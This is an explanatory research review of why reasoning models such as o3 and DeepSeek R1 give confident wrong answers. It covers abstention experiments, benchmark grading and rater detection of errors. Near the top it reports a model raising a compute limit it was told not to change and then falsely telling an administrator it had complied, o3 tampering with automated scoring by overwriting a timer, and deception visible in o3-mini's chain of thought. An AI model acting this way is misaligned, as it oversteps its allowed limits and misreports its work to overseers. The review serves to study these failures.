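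Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in o3-mini, an earlier small reasoning model. They asked it for the output of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that on difficult requests of this kind the chain of thought often reveals intentional deception, which goes further than Transluce's evidence. They suggest the cause is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. They also propose alternative hypotheses and experiments that could distinguish between them.

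Two outside tests described in OpenAI's system card complicate the answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change that limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that o3 cheated on METR's automatic scoring in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, which asked for a faster program, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by overwriting the timer. That scoring involved no human judgement, so a tendency to exploit scoring isn't by itself evidence that a model learned to fool people.

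### DeepSeek R1 and a test of summaries

In early 2025, critics of reasoning models had another example in R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek built on its non-reasoning model V3. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* drew attention to the gap between the two, and Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* reported that R1 "makes up answers" at a significantly higher rate than comparable models. The reported hallucination rates were 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3.

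However, the models were summarising texts, not answering questions. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's documents, gives each model a short text, and its own detection model, HHEM, checks the summary for anything the text doesn't support. All the information needed is in the text, so knowledge and abstention hardly matter. A true statement also counts as a hallucination if it comes from outside the text. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives the example of a text about a television show hosted by a comedian and a rapper. R1 called it a South Korean show, which was correct but not in the text.

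Vectara randomly chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one model's summary, and asked five people to review both summaries. The reviewers found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They judged 33 of R1's and 7 of V3's to be benign, meaning that common knowledge supports the addition and a reader would accept or even welcome it. That leaves 13 R1 summaries and 12 V3 summaries with a more serious hallucination.

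Vectara warns that choosing the sample this way may have inflated the benign share, but the sample still suits a comparison of the two models. Articles whose two summaries got the same verdict add equally to both hallucination rates, so the whole gap of about ten points comes from articles with different verdicts. In the sample of those articles, R1 had 26 more benign cases than V3 and one more serious case. The sample is small, at fifty articles, and HHEM may have missed errors elsewhere, but there is little evidence here that R1 misinformed readers more often.

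The choice of judge also matters. HHEM agreed with the human reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries, while a language model simply asked whether the summary contained hallucinations agreed on only 14%. A benchmark that used that kind of judge might have shown almost no gap. Because Vectara sells the detector that did best, the comparison would be worth repeating independently.

A rater might well reward the added "South Korean", and R1 may have learned to be overly helpful this way. That wouldn't be rater exploitation, because the rater would be right to approve a true and useful detail.

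### Training with an answer key alone

DeepSeek and OpenAI changed many things between one model and the next, so to isolate the effect of automatic rewards, researchers need to train a known model with that reward alone and test it before and after. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) did this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using four small open models and about 40,000 problems from mathematics competitions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A program gave one point if the model's final answer matched the known one, so on these problems "I don't know" earned no more than a wrong answer.

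The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Some were maths problems with a necessary fact removed. In one, someone writes consecutive numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The problem can't be solved without knowing where the numbers start. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Others were factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

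After training, all four models abstained less on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% after. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended up abstaining on none of those problems and on 1% of the factual questions.

No person or reward model judged any answer in this training, so the increase in invented answers can't come from fooled raters. Two of the models were base models. The other two had already gone through instruction training, which may have left habits that raters liked, but those habits were there before the experiment and can't explain the change during it.

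Song and colleagues have good evidence against another possible explanation, that reinforcement learning simply damages older skills, including abstaining. In a second version of the training, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable maths problems instead of 8%. The learning method was the same, so the difference came from what the training rewarded. The smallest model hardly changed with the 10% mixture and needed 30%.

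In exchange, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell a little, from 90% to 85% on school maths problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems.

Abstention on the unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 9% to 99% for the same model. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but this is too strong because all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside maths would also score 99%, and nobody tested whether this one could still answer easy factual questions.

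The experiment also differs from PersonQA because it used unanswerable questions rather than ones whose answers the model might not know. The scoring counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as abstaining, so a model that explained what was missing without using the phrase would count as having failed to abstain. The models were small and trained only briefly. The experiment shows that an automatic reward is enough to reduce abstention, but not how much such a reward contributed to o3's behaviour.

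### The same effect in a full training pipeline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much wider range of questions, using 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or ask about things nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog, and include the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

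The most informative comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues uses Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. This lets researchers compare supervised fine-tuning, preference training and verifiable-reward training within one pipeline. Abstention on unanswerable questions mostly improved during the first two stages, then fell after the third, which rewarded the model only for passing automatic checks on maths problems and on instructions that a program can verify. The larger version of Tülu 3 showed the same pattern.

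In Tülu 3, abstention generally rose during training towards preferred answers and fell during training towards checked answers. This counts against attributing the reasoning models' extra guesses to raters' approval. Preference training could still make errors harder to detect, because a model could abstain more often and still make its remaining errors more convincing. The exception to the pattern was questions that lacked a necessary detail, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before either kind of reward was used. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations contained too few questions of this type.

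Their best-known result is weaker evidence about rewards. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. But DeepSeek made one of the two by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate R1's written reasoning. That step used no reinforcement learning, and therefore no reward. The model may have picked up R1's habit of always giving an answer, and the comparison doesn't show where R1 got that habit. Human approval remains a possible source here, unlike in Song and colleagues' experiment.

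The reasoning often contained doubts that the answer left out, so a reader who saw only the answer got no warning. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought than in the final responses, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but still don't abstain in their answers. If this is right, at least part of the problem is how the models have learned to handle uncertainty.

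### Released models with different training

Reasoning training does not always make models less reliable on facts. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared released reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. They grouped the models by training method: imitation of written reasoning, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, or imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives some of their results, as percentages of correct answers before and after this training.

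| Models compared | Reasoning training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Imitation, then checks | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base and Z1-32B | Imitation, then checks | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-Base and RL-Zero | Checks only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | Checks only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO | Checks only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
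| Llama-3.1-8B and R1 distillation | Imitation only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

R1 did badly on Vectara's summaries but recalls facts better than V3. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full training sequence generally reduces hallucination and that either step alone increases it.

Their measure supports a weaker claim, because they report only accuracy. By that measure, o3 would have looked better than o1 on PersonQA, where its accuracy was 12 points higher but its hallucination rate was twice as high. Some of the losses in the table also aren't hallucinations. In one example, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same thought until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Repetitive reasoning appeared in 17.8% of that model's failures on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for the GLM reasoning model.

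Yao and colleagues also didn't train the models themselves, as they acknowledge. The developers used different data and different amounts of training, so the models differ in many ways besides the sequence of training steps. For Qwen3-32B, another model in their first group, they compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, which doesn't test the effect of training.

Their calibration results bear more directly on guessing. They asked each model the same question ten times, treated the share of its most common answer as its confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and correctness. DeepMath-Zero's gap was 0.156, which was 0.042 larger than that of the model it started from, while the GLM reasoning model's gap shrank from 0.146 to 0.120. Training with checks alone may therefore make a model's consistency a worse guide to whether it is right. Fooled raters can't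 explain this either, because the reward for such models was automatic.

Yao and colleagues also tried to read a model's uncertainty from its internal activity, but this experiment deserves no weight because the results table seems to contain the wrong numbers. Nearly all the reported scores are identical to the models' accuracies on TriviaQA, and one is 15.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

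The question was still open in January 2026. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of this research, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also a continuing dispute about models that went through a complete training sequence.

### Does thinking longer cause the errors?

The increase in hallucinations might come from longer chains of thought rather than from training, because a longer chain gives a model more opportunities to reason its way to a false conclusion. Researchers can test this by keeping a model's training fixed and varying how much it writes before it answers.

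In a simple version of this test, Vectara gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written about each text and asked V3 to use it for a summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than its usual 3.9%. The rate should have risen if R1's reasoning had been the source of the unsupported details. When Vectara merely told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

The results on unanswerable maths problems are less reassuring. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning of s1.1, the other reasoning model in their comparison, at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones didn't improve in one dataset and got worse in another. The results for o1 were mixed.

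Two benchmarks from 2026 found that reasoning had little overall effect on hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against an artificial world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% to as much as 27.1%.

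*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about terms and entities that don't exist. As in the earlier studies, reasoning models hallucinated more than others. They were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something exists, but did substantially worse when a question assumed that it did, for instance by asking for a date or a place. Yet a larger reasoning budget didn't raise the hallucination rate, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. At the higher settings, this model often reached its length limit before finishing, which may have lowered its measured rate.

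Taken with the before-and-after experiments, these results suggest that training is the more important cause. A model that has learned to commit to an answer will do so whether its chain of thought is short or long.

### Did later reasoning models reverse the increase?

Running PersonQA on a later reasoning model under the same conditions as o1 and o3 would directly test whether the increase in hallucination reversed. Without that test, the best comparison is between the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the small reasoning model of the next generation. The increase reversed on SimpleQA, where GPT-5-mini made only about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer correct answers, so it improved by abstaining more rather than by knowing more.

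So reasoning models probably don't have to guess as often as o3 and o4-mini did. Developers can train them to abstain, and the newer models from Google and xAI also abstain more often than their predecessors, though OpenAI's larger GPT-5.5 still rarely does.

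## Does grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" explain confident errors?

Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages a model to answer when it should abstain. It explains less well why some developers' models guess far more than others, and it doesn't explain why wrong answers sound so sure. The argument that such grading encourages guessing comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI at the time. *Nature* published a revised version with a new experiment in April 2026.

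The argument has two premises. The first is that pretraining leaves a model with errors on facts that follow no pattern, which is a theorem about a simplified version of training. The second is that post-training could then teach the model to abstain on those facts, but the model keeps guessing because developers compare models on tests where guessing scores better than abstaining. This second premise depends on how developers choose what to build and release.

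### Why pretraining leaves errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model makes errors if it imitates its training text well without having seen everything, even if the text contains no falsehoods. Nobody can prove this for every language model, because a model that always replied "I don't know" or only repeated true sentences from its training text would never hallucinate.

They do this by using the language model as a sorter of true and false statements. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can sort them with a simple rule: accept a statement if its probability is above a cutoff, and reject it otherwise. The cutoff is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem links how often the model generates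 falsehoods to how often it sorts statements wrongly:

**hallucination rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ***

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. It is much smaller than |*E*| for a fact like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff with their share of the training text.

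The factor of 2 arises when the sorter accepts a falsehood. The model generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the falsehood makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test set. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the hallucination rate as to the misclassification rate.

If the sorter rejects some true statements, it is because the model gives each of them a probability below the cutoff. A well-calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Few of those statements are true, and each true one gets very little probability, so most of the total has to go to falsehoods.

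Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. If a model put too much total probability above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions of the text, which is what pretraining optimizes for. A model would therefore have to depart from that objective to avoid errors altogether.

For a birthday that never appears in the training text, the sorter can't do better than a coin toss, so its misclassification rate is near one half. This makes the hallucination rate on such birthdays close to 100% if the model answers. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new, which gives an estimate of how often a question will concern one of these birthdays. In the earlier example, the figure was 20% because if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about a fifth of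 further ones will be new to the model.

The unavoidable errors therefore fall on facts that the model has never seen. The model could in principle memorise a fact it has seen once, but the number of these facts (called singletons) indicates how many unseen ones to expect. Kalai and colleagues prove the result by treating an unseen birthday as if someone picked the date after training ended. They can do this because nothing in the training text depends on that date, so the model can only guess it, whatever it has learned.

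The exact bound subtracts some correction terms from the singleton rate. For birthdays, with *N* training examples and a probability of at least 99%, it is

**hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ***

With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is only about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. It approaches the familiar figure of 20% as the data grow. A much higher bound is impossible, because a calibrated model that memorised everything it read and guessed the rest at random would hallucinate at almost exactly that rate.

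Simple questions can produce the errors that the theorem describes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns whose experiments largely support the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

But the singleton account doesn't explain some well-known hallucinations. Models invent references even though few real ones should be singletons, since a published paper usually appears in many places, such as its authors' web pages and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain errors in counting letters in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, which can spell the word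 out in its chain of thought, reliably counted one. The general theorem also covers these cases, but more training data of the same sort wouldn't necessarily fix them.

Even so, hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, and the second premise is meant to explain why it hasn't moved models further.

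### Why a guess beats an abstention

Under accuracy-only grading, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance. If two models know the same facts and only one abstains when unsure, the other will score higher.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even WildBench gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with hallucinations.

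The obvious remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs *L* points. If *p* is again the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the correctness threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. To set the threshold at a chosen value *t*, a tester solves for the penalty and gets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The preprint prints 2 instead of 3 for the middle value, which contradicts its own formula.) Giving *t* points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive.

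Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Candidates know the rule before they start, so they can decide when a guess is worth the risk. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks also penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in each question, an approach they call an open rubric.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the SimpleQA results of two small reasoning models to show how much the penalty matters. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The table applies the penalties to these results, although neither model had been told of any penalty.

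| Correctness threshold | Penalty for an error | GPT-5-thinking-mini, score per question | o4-mini, score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.12 | −6.51 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone. Its extra answers raised accuracy by 2 percentage points and the error rate by 49. If a correct answer earns 1 point, those extra answers improve the overall score only when the penalty for an error is less than 2/49, or about 0.04 points. Hardly anyone who relies on a chatbot for facts would set the penalty that low. With a penalty of 1 point, even the more cautious model would score lower than a model that abstained on everything, because it was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted.

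Under the usual grading, o4-mini's lead over its successor, GPT-5-mini, came from its readiness to guess, not from greater knowledge. The two models could have differed in what they knew, but when Kalai and colleagues gave o4-mini the same best-guess instruction that raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 21.8%, it got only 20.2% right.

### An experiment with stated penalties

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues examined what would happen to a developer who tried to reduce hallucinations. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and added a simple consistency check to each. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. The idea is that a model that is making up a date will probably make up a different one the second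 time.

It is slightly uncertain which OpenAI model the experiments used. The paper names GPT-5, but the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2.

The next table shows the results when the prompt contained only the question. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the penalty for a wrong answer at which the check neither gains nor loses points, which equals the correct answers lost divided by the errors avoided.

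| Model | Correct, without → with check | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 0.3 |

The consistency check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check, even though removing those errors makes up for the lost accuracy if each error is penalized at least half a point. Claude may have gained least because it already abstained on many doubtful questions, which would leave errors that it repeats consistently and the check can't catch.

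Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in every prompt, and the check no longer lowered any model's average score. With a penalty of 1, it raised the average by 12 points per hundred questions for GPT-5, 9 for Gemini, 4 for Grok and 3 for Claude. With no penalty, it raised the average by one or two points.

This reversal is less striking than it seems because Kalai and colleagues used a different check when there was no penalty. The model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the small gains came from having a second try. With a penalty of 1, the original check also helped when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. For instance, it raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 28. The check is useful mainly because of the penalty itself. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets one model do well under different rules, because it can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized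 and abstain when they are.

Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour without any check. Under a penalty of 1, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, while Claude's rose by 7 points and Gemini's by 3. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At least some of their guessing was therefore a response to unclear instructions, which a sentence in the prompt could change.

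The models abstained far too rarely. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model that answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right would have a positive score at a penalty of 3, but these models got more than a quarter of their attempted answers wrong even though they were told the penalty. Faulty questions can't account for this, because a model with perfect knowledge would still score about 0.7 at a penalty of 9 if 3% of the answer key were wrong.

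The comparison with a student who guesses because the exam rewards it doesn't fully fit this result, since such a student would stop when the rules changed. The models either couldn't distinguish their doubtful answers from the rest, or could and gave them anyway, perhaps because training had made them tend to answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, which scores models by whether acting on their stated confidence would be worthwhile, similarly finds that leading models tend to be overconfident on complex, open-ended tasks. More accurate models tended to score better, and results varied a lot between tasks.

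### How would a benchmark change a model?

Developers usually measure benchmark scores after training. A score doesn't adjust the model the way a training reward does, so the argument has to explain how benchmarks influence training. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers consider their scores when choosing data, architectures and training methods. This is plausible, and the consistency check shows what such a choice could look like, but they offer no evidence from inside a company, such as a case in which a developer dropped a method because it lowered accuracy.

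The better-supported route is through training that uses the same scoring. Verifiable-reward training often does this, and the incentive then acts on the model directly, as in the experiments of Song and colleagues. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about his work with Kalai, Vempala (2025) does not separate the two routes. He describes current evaluations as penalizing errors and "I don't know" equally, then attributes that penalty to post-training. The distinction matters because, if guessing comes mainly from training rewards, a developer can fix it without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

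A third possible cause is human annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit this preference, so language models learn to sound confident. They would then guess even if every benchmark penalised errors. The theory of Kalai and colleagues doesn't rule this out, and no one can tell from a high rate of confident errors what caused them.

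*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a related objection. Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to confident errors, that a model can't retrieve a fact and that it gains nothing by abstaining, but they don't separate the two by experiment. The 2026 study, which is meant to complement their theory, not correct it, compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve a fact in both cases, but an honest reply looks different, so a difference in behaviour should give some evidence about incentives.

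Instructing GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to give their best guess partly answers this objection, because it shows that the two models had similar knowledge but very different habits of guessing. It doesn't explain how o4-mini got its habit, since it provides no evidence about how OpenAI trained either model.

Even with search, accuracy-only grading rewards guessing on questions that have no findable answer, and Kalai and colleagues are right that some such questions will always exist. But search could make these guesses much rarer. If it settles 95% of what people ask, guessing on the remainder affects at most 5% of replies. By comparison, o4-mini got most SimpleQA questions wrong when answering from memory.

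### Do shared benchmarks explain differences between developers?

Accuracy-only leaderboards don't fully determine how readily a model guesses. Leading developers all compete on much the same public benchmarks, yet their models behave differently on SimpleQA. Without the consistency check, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 33% of the questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro abstained on 1% to 7%. Of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, Claude answered 48% wrongly instead of abstaining, GPT-5 86%, Grok 4 92% and Gemini 3 Pro 97%.

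A shared incentive can explain why all four guess too much, but the differences must come from something that isn't shared, such as the training rewards or the weight each company gives to caution. A company's published policy is a poor guide to how much its models guess. OpenAI's rules for its models rank expressing uncertainty above giving a confident answer that may be wrong, yet GPT-5 got 44% of these questions wrong and abstained on 7%.

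Differences within one company are even harder to attribute to leaderboards. OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-5-mini within the same year, while the prominent benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. The later model had lower accuracy on SimpleQA but far fewer errors, so OpenAI accepted the trade that accuracy-only grading is supposed to discourage. A developer can therefore resist pressure from leaderboards, at least for a small model and on this test.

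A model does not need to be large to abstain well. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model with no knowledge of the language can answer "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. o4-mini's small size alone is therefore unlikely to explain why it guessed so often.

Evidence from three companies is too limited to show whether models changed in response to the net score that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, which sets a correctness threshold of 0.5. The next models from Google and xAI abstained much more than their predecessors, perhaps because the developers responded to the new incentive, as the theory would predict. But they may have had other reasons, such as complaints from customers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abstained less than GPT-5 despite facing the same leaderboard.

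### Putting the penalty into training

If a reward that ignores abstention causes guessing, changing the reward should reduce guessing. It did in Song and colleagues' second training run, where rewarding abstention on unanswerable problems restored it but lowered accuracy by a few points. That drop is the barrier Kalai and colleagues describe, because someone comparing the two versions by accuracy alone would choose the one that makes things up.

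Unlike Song and colleagues' method, an error penalty doesn't require the developer to know in advance which questions have no answer. The developer can use ordinary questions with known answers, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtract *L* for an error. Over many training questions, answering scores better on average than abstaining only on the kinds of question the model gets right more often than the threshold. The model can therefore learn the limits of its knowledge without anyone labeling them. One recent attempt to train for this goal is TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method for making models more truthful, which is cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

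Another approach is to reward calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), on training models to reason about their uncertainty. A simple reward shows how this can work. Suppose that a model gives an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and in either case loses the squared difference between *q* and that result. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

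*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The average score is highest, at *p*², when the reported confidence *q* equals *p*, the chance that the answer is right. The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its true confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence, and −0.80 if it claims to be certain. With accuracy-only grading, it would average 0.10 in both cases.

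Without the point for a correct answer, a model could earn the full reward for calibration by giving only wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in each. For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues warn against treating the calibration error published with Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks they examined, as a hallucination rate.

With both kinds of reward, the developer still has to choose a threshold for answering, and no formula can determine it. The right threshold depends on the question, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up load limit for a lift could kill someone. Users rarely state a threshold, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that sorting every reply into correct, wrong or abstained ignores the many ways to express partial certainty, such as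 answering "some time in autumn".

### What changes when the judge can miss errors

This mechanism matters for rater exploitation mainly because it works even with a perfect grader. The grader has the answer key and marks every error as wrong, but a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises the expected score even when the detection rate is 100%, so a rise in confident errors does not show that anyone was fooled.

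An answer key rewards specific answers, which is why "30 September" can score and "some time in autumn" can't. It doesn't reward a confident tone or invented supporting detail. "It may have been 30 September, but I'm not sure" earns the same point as a flat assertion, as long as the grader accepts it as an answer. If training makes models sound more confident or invent more detail, something else in the reward must favour this, and raters' preferences are an obvious candidate.

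Kalai and colleagues concede an exception when a language-model grader marks a wrong answer as correct. Four of the ten benchmarks they examined use language models as graders, so a convincing error can earn a point on those benchmarks. The incentive is the same as in rater exploitation, even though no human rater is involved, because a model can gain by making its errors harder for the grader to recognise.

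The remedy depends on detection too. With a detection rate of *d* and a penalty of *L* points for each detected error, the earlier formula for the expected reward from a rater becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*dL*

If abstaining earns zero, the correctness threshold becomes 1 − 1/(*d*(1 + *L*)), or zero where that number is negative. The table shows how this threshold falls as the judge misses more errors.

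| Penalty for a detected error | Judge catches every error | Judge catches 70% | Judge catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

With a judge who catches 30% of errors, a penalty of 1 gives the model no reason to abstain. A developer who set a penalty of 3, intending a confidence threshold of 0.75, would in effect get a threshold of 0.17. Raising the penalty further would raise the threshold, but it would also increase the reward for hiding errors. Without a penalty, an error the judge misses earns one point more than an error the judge catches. With a penalty of 3, it earns four points more. Penalising errors is a sound remedy when answers are graded against a key, but when a hurried person grades them, it strengthens the incentive to make errors that the person won't notice.

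## Do human raters and reward models prefer confident errors?

Human raters usually prefer the truth when they can recognise it, but they catch fewer errors in assertive text and are biased against answers that express doubt. Reward models can be even more biased against doubt. Some models tested in 2026 often score a wrong answer stated without hedging above a correct one that begins "I'm not entirely sure". The evidence that raters favour agreement over truth is weaker, and it depends on who the raters are.

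### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of model responses to see whether people would still find the errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They instructed the models to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked the errors in each response, and the researchers then checked a subset more carefully.

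The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that every error the crowdworkers reported was real. If some weren't, the crowdworkers missed even more.

| Hidden instruction | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by researchers | Detection rate, at most | Undetected errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
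| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 16% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 22% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 5% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, but the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers checked only about 60 responses of each kind, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three responses and could easily be chance. The difference between assertive and cautious responses is much larger, but wording may not explain all of it, because the cautious responses also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

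The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes to check each pair for seven kinds of error. Their general impression of a response also seems to have affected their judgement of its facts. When Hosking and colleagues paired a response with the wrong prompt, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, although its facts hadn't changed.

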